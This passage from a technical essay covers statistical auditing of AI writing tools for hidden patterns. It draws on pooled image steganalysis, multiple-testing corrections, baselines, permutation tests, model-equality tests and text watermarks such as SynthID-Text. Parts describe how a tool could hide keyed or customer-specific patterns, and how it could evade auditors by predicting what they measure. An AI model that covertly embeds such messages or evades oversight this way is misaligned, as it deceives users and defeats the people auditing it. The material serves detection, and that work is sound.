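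The nearest equivalent for a writing tool would be to leave the choice between "although" and "though" alone and hide information in choices that auditors measure badly, such as how to paraphrase a sentence. An auditor who tracks only features that are easy to measure could collect a million documents and still learn little about those choices.

The hider's advantage depends on predicting what the auditor will measure. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) gave each side one of four detectors and tested batches of 16 to 4,096 images. They compared how much the hider could conceal when the auditor's error rate stayed at 20%. A cautious hider divided the data so that each image shifted the detector's output by the same amount. When both sides used the same detector, the amount this hider could conceal grew as the batch size raised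 to a power between roughly 0.8 and 0.85.

The hider generally did worse when the auditor used a different detector. In the worst pairing for the cautious hider, its advantage disappeared and the power fell to 0.5, the ordinary square root. For a greedier hider, which filled the images its own detector rated safest, the power fell as low as 0.13 when that detector was outdated. An auditor with the weaker detector still reduced how much the hider could safely send, but by less. Auditors of writing tools therefore have good reason to keep their list of features private and to change it from time to time.

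More documents may not help an auditor at first. Dworetzky and Fridrich, in *Explaining the Bag Gain in Batch Steganography*, studied hiders who send a fixed average amount of data per image. As small batches grew, pooled detectors initially detected the hiding less reliably, because the hider could spread the data among more images. The square root law implies that a hider who uses an imperfect method and keeps up a fixed rate will eventually lose this advantage, but an audit of a few dozen documents might be too small for that to happen.

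### Searching for many patterns at once

So far the auditor has known which option to count. In practice, the auditor has thousands of word pairs, punctuation habits and sentence forms to check, and each could be biased in either direction. Every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The standard correction is to divide the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 1% with a million tests, each test needs a false alarm rate of one in 100 million, which raises the z-score needed for an alarm from 2.3 to 5.6. With a *d* of 0.02 and a test that misses half of the biased tools, the sample needed rises from about 3,400 choices to about 20,000. Running a million tests instead of one requires only about six times as much text because extreme z-scores become rare very quickly.

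| Patterns tested | z-score needed for an alarm | Choices needed | Documents at ten choices each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3,400 | 340 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 11,400 | 1,140 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 19,700 | 1,970 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.7 | 28,100 | 2,810 |

The last column assumes ten relevant choices per document, which is realistic only for a pattern that covers many kinds of choice. A pattern that involves only one kind needs more documents. To test a preference for "although", for example, the auditor needs 20,000 places where the tool could have written either "although" or "though". If such a place occurs once in every five documents, the auditor needs 100,000 documents.

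The correction also depends on an accurate count of the tests. An auditor who browses the edits, notices something odd and then tests it has in effect tested every oddity they might have noticed, and that number can't be known. The auditor can avoid this problem by writing down the suspected pattern and then testing it on new documents. Because this is a single test, it needs only 3,400 choices for a 50% chance of confirming a bias of 0.02. An auditor who can submit texts to the tool can collect new choices at any time.

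A tool could also lean slightly on many features without pushing any of them far enough to trigger an alarm. To catch this, the auditor can add up the squares of the z-scores, so that biases in either direction raise the total. For 1,000 independent features, an honest tool's total should be about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. If a tool's bias shifts each feature's expected z-score by only 0.5, hardly any feature will reach the threshold of 4.3 in the table, but the total will rise by about 250, more than five standard deviations. This would show that the tool differs from the baseline, but not what the pattern is. The test is also very sensitive to small errors in the baseline, since they add up across features in the same way.

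### Why a keyed pattern is not on the list

All these searches depend on a pattern that always leans in the same direction. A tool with a secret key can vary the direction from place to place. For example, it could combine the key with the four words before each choice and use the result to decide whether to favor "although" or "though". It would favor each word in about half of the places, so the total for each would match an honest editor's. Counting "although" would then not reveal the pattern, however many documents the auditor collected.

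Someone with the key can count matches instead of words, and the expected z-score is 2*d*√*n* as before. An auditor without the key could try to list the contexts separately, such as "although" after "and" or "although" after "but". That might work if the direction depended only on the word before, since common words recur often enough to provide thousands of examples each. But four-word sequences seldom recur, so most contexts on the list would have one example or none.

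The auditor could in principle test every possible key as a separate pattern. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Correcting for that many tests raises the threshold only to a z-score of about 13.4, which a tool with a *d* of 0.02 would be expected to reach after 112,000 choices, or about 11,200 documents. A busy newsroom could supply that much text within a year, but no computer could test all the keys. The search could be feasible if the key were short or carelessly chosen.

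### Finding one account among many

Pooling everything can also hide a pattern. Suppose a tool has 1,000 customers with 1,000 choices each, and treats one customer differently, with a *d* of 0.1. In a pooled count of all one million choices, the expected z-score is 0.2. For that customer alone it is 6.3, well above the 4.3 needed when testing 1,000 customers. An auditor who suspects that a tool singles out customers should therefore pool the documents within each customer's account and then compare the accounts.

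Image researchers have studied a similar problem, finding one user who sends hidden messages on a network of otherwise innocent users. Ker and Pevný's *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets* (2012) uses up to 200 images from each of up to 4,000 users of a social networking site. The method compares users with each other, so it needs no examples of hidden messages or prior knowledge of the hiding method.

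*Universal Batch Steganalysis* (Pevný, 2014) describes a method for ranking users by how unusual their images are. Software first reduces each image to 274 numerical features. It then calculates a distance between every pair of users, based on how differently their images are distributed across those features. Finally, it gives each user a score called the local outlier factor, which compares the user's distance from their nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own. A user in a crowd scores about 1, and so does a user in a sparse but evenly spaced group. A user much further out than their neighbours gets a higher score and ranks higher.

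To test the ranking, the researchers drew groups of 100, 400 or 1,600 users, took 100 images from each user, and planted hidden data in one user's images. They repeated this 500 times for each setting. That user ranked first with the larger amounts of hidden data, but the ranking was much less reliable with the smallest amounts.

The ranking got worse when the team switched to a newer, larger set of 7,850 features. Other researchers had found these features more sensitive, but the noise across so many dimensions obscured the signal. The team then condensed the features into a few combinations that reacted strongly to hidden data and weakly to the content of the picture. In groups of 100, the guilty user's average rank was between 1.1 and 2.1 when the combinations were tuned to the hiding program that user had used. Tuning them to a different program sometimes worked as well, but in the worst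 case the average rank was about 26.

A ranking always has someone at the top, even if everyone is innocent. Each of these trials had exactly one guilty user, which an auditor can't assume. Pevný attributes false accusations mainly to differences between people's cameras and images, and treats a high rank as a lead rather than proof. One partial remedy was a detector that could return "don't know" for images unlike any in its training data. For images from unfamiliar sources, this cut the false alarm rate from 16.5% to about 4%, but the detector returned "don't know" for more than half of the images. An auditor with thousands of documents could accept losing half of them in exchange for fewer false alarms.

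For a writing tool, the features would be how often it picks each option for each customer. The auditor should measure this by comparing each text before and after editing, because finished texts would mostly show which customers write unusually. A customer's high rank is a reason to suspect the tool of adding a pattern, not to suspect the customer. The ranking works only if most customers' documents are free of the pattern. If the tool adds the same pattern to everyone's documents, no customer stands out, so the auditor has to compare the tool with something else.

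### Learned pooling and the gap in text research

Recent work replaces hand-designed pooling formulas with trained ones. Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich noted in *Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* that simple statistical models don't describe well how modern detectors respond to hidden data. In *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis*, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to combine a detector's outputs for a whole batch into one verdict. The transformer can handle batches that vary in size and amount of hidden data, and was more accurate than earlier pooling methods.

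A trained pooler could suit audits of writing tools, where the number of documents varies. But to train it, an auditor would have to make many example batches with a known hidden pattern. A pooler trained on one kind of pattern might also miss another, as happened when Pevný's team tuned their features to the wrong hiding program.

All of these experiments used images, while research on text has mostly studied single documents. The same method of pooling evidence works for any kind of count, but researchers have to measure its error rates for edited prose on samples of that prose.

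An auditor can measure a test's sensitivity and false alarm rate using edits from a tool they trust. To measure sensitivity, they could force 4% of the choices towards one option, which gives a *d* of 0.02, and count how many documents the test needs to detect the pattern. Running the same test on the untouched edits would show the false alarm rate.

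## Establishing what an honest editor would have done

### How a small baseline error becomes a false alarm

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows how often an honest editor picks each option. In practice the auditor has to estimate this, and pooling many documents magnifies any mistake in the estimate.

Ker ran into this problem with images. The pooled tests assumed that a detector's readings on untouched images average zero. On the 14,000 stock photographs, the average was off by only 0.00018, on a scale where 1 is a completely full image. On other kinds of image, such as uncompressed colour photographs, it was often off by 0.005 or more. An innocent person's large collection of those photographs would give the same readings as a collection in which someone had filled every image to 0.5% of its capacity, so no pooled test of the readings could tell the two apart.

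The same thing happens with text. Suppose honest editors write "although" 51% of the time and the auditor assumes 50%. An honest tool then seems to have a *d* of 0.01, and its expected z-score is 0.02√*n*, which is 0.6 after 1,000 choices, 2 after 10,000 and 6.3 after 100,000. With a correct baseline, an honest editor would score 6.3 or more about once in several billion tests, so the auditor would be extremely confident in a wrong conclusion. Collecting more documents reduces the random error but not the error in the baseline.

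Measuring the baseline accurately takes a lot of text too. If the auditor estimates it from *m* independent choices by an honest editor, the standard error is up to 0.5/√*m*. Getting that down to a tenth of a percentage point takes 250,000 choices.

Ker suggested two ways to handle an uncertain baseline. The first is to subtract the largest plausible error from the result. An auditor who allows for an error of one percentage point would treat a *d* of 0.02 as 0.01, which raises the sample needed for an expected z-score of 5 from 15,625 choices to 62,500. No amount of text would then reveal a bias of 0.01 or less. The second is to make no assumption about the average and look only for items that stand out from the rest. This catches a tool that concentrates its pattern in a few documents but misses one that spreads it evenly.

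*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this kind of error in text. It estimates the share of sentences in scientific papers that a language model had substantially changed, by comparing word frequencies with those in papers from 2020 and in model-generated text. ChatGPT was released on the last day of November 2022, so the estimate for that month should have been close to zero. It was 2.4% for computer science abstracts and 3.4% for those in Nature journals. Both figures are within the error of up to about 3.5 percentage points that the team had already found by testing the method on mixtures of known composition. An error of this size matters little when the estimate is 22.5%, as it was for computer science abstracts by September 2024, but it would matter a great deal to an auditor looking for a tool that manipulates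 2% of its choices.

### The habits of honest AI editors

Ordinary human writing is a poor baseline for an AI tool. Language models have strong and consistent habits, so comparing the tool with human writers will produce very large z-scores even if its edits contain no hidden pattern.

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) analysed 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. That year, 454 words were well above the prediction, compared with at most 190 in any year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Nearly all the pandemic words were about subject matter, such as "remdesivir", whereas 379 of the 2024 words were stylistic, mostly verbs and adjectives. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts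 as predicted.

Kobak and colleagues concluded from the size of the excess that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year, had gone through a language model. The writers had no common plan, but they had used a handful of tools that tend to produce similar wording.

The contrast is even greater in direct comparisons of human and model text. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) counted "emphasize" 16 times in human-written English and 5,180 times in model-written English. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that variants of "it is important to note" became seven to nine times as common in papers that a language model had modified. In abstracts from the publisher MDPI, *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that "underscore" rose from 0.1% of abstracts in 2021 to 2.5%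 in 2025, while "thus" fell from 4.8% to 2.6%. An auditor who compared a tool's use of "thus" with the 2021 figure might well suspect a hidden pattern.

A trained detector can often recognise AI editing in a single document. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models edit human texts from before the release of large language models, using instructions from a pool of 303, and write new texts to match. The detector then sorted finished texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-written without seeing the original drafts, and got 90.2% right. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection, so they have an interest in good results. The models' edits were easy to recognise even though the models had no hidden message to add.

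The same study shows how much an honest baseline depends on what the user asks for and on who wrote the draft. The team ran 197 human-written texts through Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, using nine of its default instructions, which produced 1,768 edited versions. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest EditLens scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. In a separate test, one round of AI editing raised the score of human-written texts by 0.38 on average but lowered the score of AI-written texts by only 0.05. An honest tool will therefore leave quite different traces in customers' documents depending on whether they ask for proofreading or rewriting, and whether they draft by hand or with a chatbot.

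ChatGPT's answers contained narrow no-break spaces, which Rumi suspected were a watermark and OpenAI blamed on training. People almost never type that character, so a human baseline shows that the models differed from human writers, but not which explanation is right. Comparing copies of the model saved at different stages of training might settle the question if the spaces became gradually more common, but only OpenAI could do that. Outsiders could have tested whether the positions of the spaces changed with the user's account. If they didn't, the spaces could hardly have been identifying the user.

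### The author's own text

An auditor with before-and-after pairs can use the author's draft as the baseline. This controls for the topic and the author's dialect and favourite words. If an author writes "although" 80% of the time, a high count in the finished article is not evidence against the tool.

An honest editor would also change the draft, mostly where the author wrote badly. The auditor can use the draft to see what the tool changed, but needs another source to determine what changes an honest editor would have made.

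Another problem with using an author's older writing is that people's vocabulary changes, now partly because of AI. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites work by Yakura and colleagues on podcasts and academic talks, which found that the use of "delve" and similar words in spontaneous speech rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Some of the AI vocabulary in published papers may therefore come from people who picked it up and wrote it themselves. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate this from direct use of AI, though they expect this effect to be much smaller and slower.

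Writing untouched by AI is also getting hard to find. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) extrapolated 2018–2022 trends and estimated that 89% of biomedical papers had excess AI vocabulary by December 2025. From the trend, they expected 33% of abstracts to contain "these", but 50% did. They acknowledge that the projection gets less reliable each year, as some people copy the style of language models and others deliberately avoid it. Surveys still support a high figure. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, over 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing assistance.

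A smaller study by Fırat Mıhcı covers the most recent years, examining 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026, according to TechRadar's *'The disguise becomes part of the answer key'*. After late 2022, AI-associated words rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics, but only from 0.9 to 1.3 in mathematics, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Mıhcı warns that detectors trained on older writing could flag authors whose natural vocabulary now resembles a model's. He founded HumanizeMy.ai and may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the larger academic studies also found a sharp rise in AI-associated words.

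A change in an author's texts may have nothing to do with word choice. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Biomedical papers seemed to grow more alike faster after 2022, as language models were spreading. Much of the similarity came from standard passages about licensing, data and author contributions. When the team filtered out 105 stock phrases, the trend looked much steadier. An auditor could similarly attribute changes in a company's letters to a new writing tool when they came from a template adopted in the same month.

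### Other editors given the same draft

The auditor can instead give the same drafts to several other editors, human or AI, and see what they change, which the author's own text doesn't show. This controls for both the content of the drafts and the author.

Honest editors disagree. Suppose five of them edit the same drafts and choose "although" 48%, 50%, 55%, 57% and 61% of the time. Their average is about 54%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The tool under audit chooses it 60% of the time. Over 10,000 choices, that is nearly 12 standard deviations above a fixed baseline of 54%, but it is only about one standard deviation above the average when measured against the spread between honest editors. Another million choices from the tool would make little difference, because most of the uncertainty comes from how much honest editors vary. The auditor needs more editors to measure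 that variation well.

The choice of editors can greatly change the answer. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two earlier studies that estimated AI use in the same set of computer science abstracts from early 2024. Both prompted popular models to determine what AI writing looks like, but their estimates were 35% and 18%. An auditor who prompts a few models to act as honest editors has a different goal but would face the same difficulty.

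Many writing tools run on models from the same few companies. If the suspect tool and the comparison tools share a model with a hidden pattern, they will all show the pattern and comparing them won't reveal it. Choosing tools with unrelated models reduces this risk, but their edits will also differ more for innocent reasons.

### Earlier versions of the tool

Comparing a tool's edits with its own earlier edits controls for most of its tendencies. The comparison works well if the auditor has edits from before the pattern appeared, for instance from before an attacker altered the model, but it fails if the pattern was there from the start.

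Honest updates also change how a tool writes, sometimes quickly. Bekkerman and colleagues tracked 14,484 word forms and found that 796 surged after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then dropped. "Delve", one of the 71, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, followed 17 words typical of AI. By 2024, 11 of them were more than twice as frequent as in 2021–2022, but by 2026 only six still were. An auditor who used a 2024 model as the baseline for a 2026 model would therefore find large differences even if no one had done anything wrong.

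The users may be changing as well. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta found that use of "delve" began to fall soon after people identified it as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while use of "significant", another word ChatGPT favours, kept rising. They suggest that some writers had begun to select or rewrite the model's output. The tool's output, saved before the writer revises it, can show whether the model or the writer dropped the word, which the finished text can't.

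*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap way to monitor a model for changes. A user queries a service once to record its behaviour, then checks repeatedly whether the model is still the same. The method keeps the repeated checks cheap because they account for most of the cost of long-term monitoring. An auditor can use a positive result to decide when to look more closely, but the cause could be a routine update.

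### The same document many times

An auditor who can submit texts to the tool can hold the draft constant by submitting the same document many times, say fifty. If the tool writes "although" in a certain place 26 times and "though" 24 times, both words are real options there. If it writes "although" all fifty times, it is probably following a rule, and the auditor should not treat the word choice there as random.

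Submitting the same document repeatedly measures the tool's randomness well but doesn't show what an honest editor would do. A tool that adds the same mark to all fifty copies will look perfectly consistent. The service might also save its first answer and return it each time, leaving the auditor with one edit instead of fifty, or it might treat fifty identical submissions as a sign of testing. And a document written for an audit may lack whatever would trigger the pattern in a customer's draft.

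### Changing one thing that should not matter

The strongest design needs no outside baseline because it compares the tool with itself under two conditions. The auditor submits two copies of each text that differ only in one detail an honest editor would ignore, and checks whether the edits depend on that detail. For example, an auditor who suspects that a tool edits cover letters differently depending on the employer could address one copy of each letter to Harlow and the other to Marsden, two invented firms of the same kind.

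1. Before collecting any data, the auditor writes down what will vary (the firm's name), what to count (how often the tool picks the longer of two synonyms), and the false alarm rate they will accept.
2. The auditor writes a set of letters and makes two copies of each, identical except for the name.
3. The auditor submits all the copies in random order, each in a new session, with the same account and the same instruction. The random order makes it unlikely that an update halfway through will affect one firm's letters more than the other's.
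4. A script counts the longer synonyms in each edited letter without using the firm's name.
5. For each letter, the auditor subtracts the Marsden count from the Harlow count, then adds up the differences.
6. The auditor repeats the sum after swapping the two names in randomly chosen pairs, and does this thousands of times. The proportion of these totals at least as far from zero as the real one is the p-value, the chance of a difference this large if the name has no effect.

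The last step is a permutation test. The table shows what eight letters with ten choices each might produce.

| Letter | Longer synonyms, Harlow | Longer synonyms, Marsden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 7 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| Total | 49 | 39 | +10 |

The tool picked the longer word 61% of the time for Harlow and 49% for Marsden. With only eight letters, the auditor can check all 256 ways of swapping the names instead of sampling them. Sixteen of them give a total of at least 10 in either direction, so the p-value is 6.25%, which isn't enough for an accusation. If the auditor submitted 40 letters and got each of these eight results five times, the total would be 50 out of a possible 60, and the p-value would be about one in a million.

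The auditor did not need to know how often an honest editor picks the longer synonym. If the tool tends to pick long words, it does so in both copies, and the tendency cancels out. The test also works when choices within a letter are correlated, because each swap moves the letter's whole count at once.

Using identical drafts can also greatly reduce the amount of text needed. Suppose the firm's name shifts the tool's choices by two percentage points. If every choice is otherwise a coin toss, reaching an expected z-score of 5 takes about 31,000 choices for each firm. But a tool given the same draft twice will often make the same choice both times. If it picks its preferred word 95% of the time in each place, with the preferred word varying from place to place, reaching the same score takes only about 6,000 choices for each firm.

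The design depends on choosing a detail that shouldn't matter. The recipient is a risky choice if one is a bank and the other a close friend, since a good editor would make the letter to the bank more formal. Even two similar firms can lead to different edits if one name is much longer and makes a sentence awkward. The auditor can measure such effects by running the same test on several pairs of names that nobody has a reason to treat differently.

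Topic is even harder to test in isolation, because changing it usually means changing the text. The closest thing to a clean test is to swap a single name in otherwise identical sentences, which is also how an auditor would look for political slant.

To test whether edits depend on who the user is, an auditor can submit identical texts from different accounts. However, the accounts may differ in other ways, such as having saved preferences or being given a new version that the provider is testing on some customers. The auditor should therefore use several accounts in each group and shuffle the group labels by account rather than by document. With five accounts in each group, there are 252 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.8%, however many documents each account submits.

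Dates have a different problem. An auditor can change the date typed in a letter but can't submit the letter on Monday and Friday at the same time, so any difference between the two sets of edits might come from an update to the editor on Wednesday. Repeating the comparison over many weeks makes that explanation less likely.

A tool that adds the same mark to everyone's text will pass all of these tests, so finding the mark still requires a key or a comparison with other editors.

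### Comparing whole outputs

Counting synonyms works only if the auditor has guessed that the pattern is hidden in the choice of synonyms. Comparing whole outputs is more general. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops a way to do this for customers who pay a company to run a language model and want to know whether they are getting the model it advertises.

The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, software compares pairs of answers token by token and counts the positions where they match. If both run the same model, an answer from the service should match one from the trusted copy about as often as two answers from the trusted copy match each other. Writing *S* for the average number of matches, with *P* for the trusted copy and *Q* for the service, the test calculates

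*S*(*P*,*P*) + *S*(*Q*,*Q*) − 2*S*(*P*,*Q*)

The expected result is zero if the two models are the same, and a clearly positive result is evidence that they differ. To decide what counts as clearly positive, the customer can draw repeated samples from the trusted copy or shuffle the answers between the two groups, as in the permutation test.

Gao and colleagues tested this with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia in five languages and answers of up to 50 tokens. They compared original models with versions that had a watermark or stored their weights with less precision. With about ten answers per prompt from each side, or 250 per side, and a false alarm rate of 5%, the median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. In a typical case, the test would therefore miss a real difference nearly a quarter of the time. The test was much weaker against fp16, a number format that alters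 a model only slightly.

They then audited 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. At a false alarm rate of 5%, chance would explain one or two. The test doesn't show why a service differs. A company might alter a model to save money or set it up incorrectly.

The test is also sensitive to harmless changes. Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a little extra training on code, then tested it on Wikipedia passages. Even after one pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the difference more than half the time. A regularly updated writing tool would often set off this kind of alarm.

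*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local reference copy. It uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the service's output. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread.

Honest companies can run the same model in many legitimate ways, so *API-TAIL* (2026) treats honest behaviour as a range rather than a single distribution. Its audit met its false alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services and detected 10% substitution of another model with a few hundred requests. This is good evidence, although 26 successes out of 26 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

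Auditors of writing tools can borrow the idea, but they rarely have a trusted copy of the model. They can instead use an earlier version of the tool, or edits from another account, as the second sample. They also have to line up each edited text with the original draft before comparing, because one extra word near the start shifts every later word. They will probably need many more samples, because a watermark can affect nearly every token, while a pattern in a lightly edited document might affect one choice in ten.

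### When the baseline comes from different texts

A baseline that works well for one kind of document can be bad for another, just as one detector trained on news articles did no better than chance on film reviews. Researchers who study hidden messages in images call this problem cover source mismatch.

Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on material unlike its training data. Its F1 score dropped from 90.4% to 86.6% on business emails and to 85.0% on text from a model not included in that data.

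The baseline for honest editing also depends on the writers' backgrounds. Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023, the words now typical of AI were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers. By 2025 the gap had nearly closed. Their estimates of AI use that year ranged from 28% of papers in the UK to 85% in South Korea. An auditor who applied a baseline built from British authors' texts to Korean authors' texts could easily mistake ordinary AI editing for a hidden pattern.

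One solution is for the test to give no verdict on unfamiliar material, like the image detector that could return "don't know". *Real-world actor-based image steganalysis via classifier inconsistency detection* (Lerch-Hostalot and Megías, 2023) applies this to whole accounts. Its method labels an account innocent or guilty, or discards it if its images differ too much from the training data.

To find out whether a detector suits an account's images, the researchers hide a new message in a copy of each one. The copy of a clean image holds one message, and the copy of an image that already held a message holds two. One classifier sorts the original images into clean and message-carrying, and another sorts the copies by whether they hold one message or two. If the first classifier labels an image clean, the second should find one message in its copy. When the two often contradict each other,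 they can't be trusted on that account's images. Accuracy stayed above 80% even when the mismatch was severe, which is high enough to help decide which accounts to investigate but far too low to justify accusing anyone.

An auditor could try something similar with text by adding a known pattern to a customer's edited documents and checking that the test responds as it did in training. If it doesn't, the auditor should exclude that customer. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías assume that each account has plenty of images from one source and that the hiding method is one they trained on. Many customers of a writing tool would not meet the first condition, because the same person may use it for both legal briefs and birthday invitations.

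## Watermarks as declared hidden patterns

A text watermark is a keyed statistical pattern in word choices that lets the key holder recognise a model's text. Several large AI companies now add one openly, partly because EU law requires it. An auditor who finds a keyed pattern in a tool's edits therefore has to check whether it is the watermark the provider announced.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, *δ*, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by *e*^*δ*. Suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely, only "big" is green, and *δ* is 2. The model will write "big" 88% of the time. If "large"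 had started at 99%, the model would still write it 93% of the time, so the watermark mostly affects choices between words of similar probability.

The split changes with the preceding words, so "big" is green in some places and red in others. Anyone with the key can recompute each split and count the green tokens. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, give the test as

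*z* = (*g* − *pT*) / √(*Tp*(1 − *p*))

where *g* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens and *p* is the share of green tokens in human writing. This is the z-score from the "although" example, with matches counted instead of a particular word. If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2, which human writing would reach about once in 90,000 texts.

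Some watermarks use the same word preferences everywhere. In 2022, He and colleagues proposed one for companies that sell translations or summaries and worry that a customer will train a rival model on them. The service consistently replaces certain words with chosen synonyms, and a model trained on its output learns the same preferences. The company then tests many of the rival's replies together. If the replies used the service's preferred synonym in 280 of 400 places, where other models would use it half the time, the z-score would be 8. Such a mark is easy to test for, but anyone who compares word frequencies can find it. In later work that year, He and colleagues made the choice of synonym depend on the surrounding grammar so that the mark would be harder to find.

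### The SynthID-Text tournament

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024. The software chooses each token through a tournament among possible next tokens. It draws candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. It uses a key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a value of 0 or 1, called a g-value. It then compares candidates in pairs, advances the one with the higher g-value, and breaks ties at random. Each round uses a different key. A tournament with *m* rounds has 2^*m* entries, or 512 for nine rounds.

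Suppose a single round compares two entries, each equally likely to be "big" or "large". They will be different words half the time. Where the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0, "big" wins whenever it is drawn at least once, which is 75% of the time. In other contexts the key gives "large" the higher value or gives both words the same value, so each word still appears about half the time overall. But the winner's g-value averages 0.625 instead of 0.5, and the key holder can detect the difference. About 144 such choices give an expected z-score of 3. If one word has a probability of 99%, the average is only 0.505, and reaching the same expected score takes about 92,000 choices.

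The detector recomputes the g-values of the words in the text and averages them. Google also offers a detector trained on examples. *TextSeal* (2026) argues against using a trained detector where a false alarm could become a wrongful accusation, because nobody can formally audit how it decides. It uses a z-score instead:

*Z* = (*S* − *Nμ*₀) / (*σ*₀√*N*)

Here *S* is the total score of *N* tokens, and *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation of a token's score in unmarked text. An auditor can add up the g-values without weights, since Google's weighted version performs about the same, according to *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025).

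Detection often fails even when the model writes the whole text. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) used SynthID-Text to watermark answers from two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the plain averaging detector detected 39% of the watermarked answers at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. It did little better than chance on program code. At least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had few choices about what to write next.

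### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini's consumer products since 2024. Anthropic adapted the method for Claude and explained its version in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026). The company says that a key and a few preceding words determine choices that would otherwise depend on a random number. It also says that the watermark adds no hidden characters, has no practical effect on quality, and carries nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat.

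Raschka points out in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* that the method acts only when the software picks a token, so a company can add it to an existing model without retraining. Anthropic has since done that with its older models. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. For six of the older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

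The watermark applies only to words that Claude chooses. If a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, Anthropic says the mark can exist only in the corrections, "which might be too few to register". A translation carries the mark throughout, since Claude chooses every word.

In August, Anthropic promised a detection service "soon", and by early December it was in private preview. Regulators, news organisations, independent researchers, educational organisations and some others can apply, as can selected businesses that have to check their own output. So an academic auditor might get access, but an ordinary customer probably would not.

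OpenAI announced its own watermark on 5 October 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), quoting The Verge, calls it textGrain and reports OpenAI's claim that it "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID. Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026) reports that the company planned to add it to eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU over the following weeks, and notes that edits and short passages make detection harder. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) says access to the detector will start with researchers.

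### Pooling proofread documents

Anthropic's statement about proofreading is about one document, but corrections that are too few to identify a marked tool in one document can identify it across a hundred. Suppose the tool makes five corrections per document in places where the key can affect the choice, and 70% of them match the key instead of the 50% expected by chance. One document has an expected 3.5 matches instead of 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.12, which gives an expected z-score of 0.9. A hundred documents have an expected 350 matches instead of 250, with a standard deviation of 11.2, which gives an expected z-score of 8.9.

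This calculation requires the key, and the tool must have used the same scheme and key throughout. If half the documents came from a model with a different key, their corrections would match only by chance, and the expected z-score would drop to 4.5.

The choices must also be independent. If the tool makes the same correction after the same words in fifty documents, the key produces the same result each time, so the fifty corrections are only one piece of evidence. The auditor should therefore count each combination of context and word once. Business letters are especially likely to cause this problem because they reuse stock phrases.

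Without before-and-after pairs, the author's own words dilute this evidence. If the auditor scores every word of the hundred finished texts, at 500 words each, the expected z-score is back to 0.9. The auditor would need about 3,100 documents to reach an expected score of 5, compared with 32 when scoring the corrections alone.

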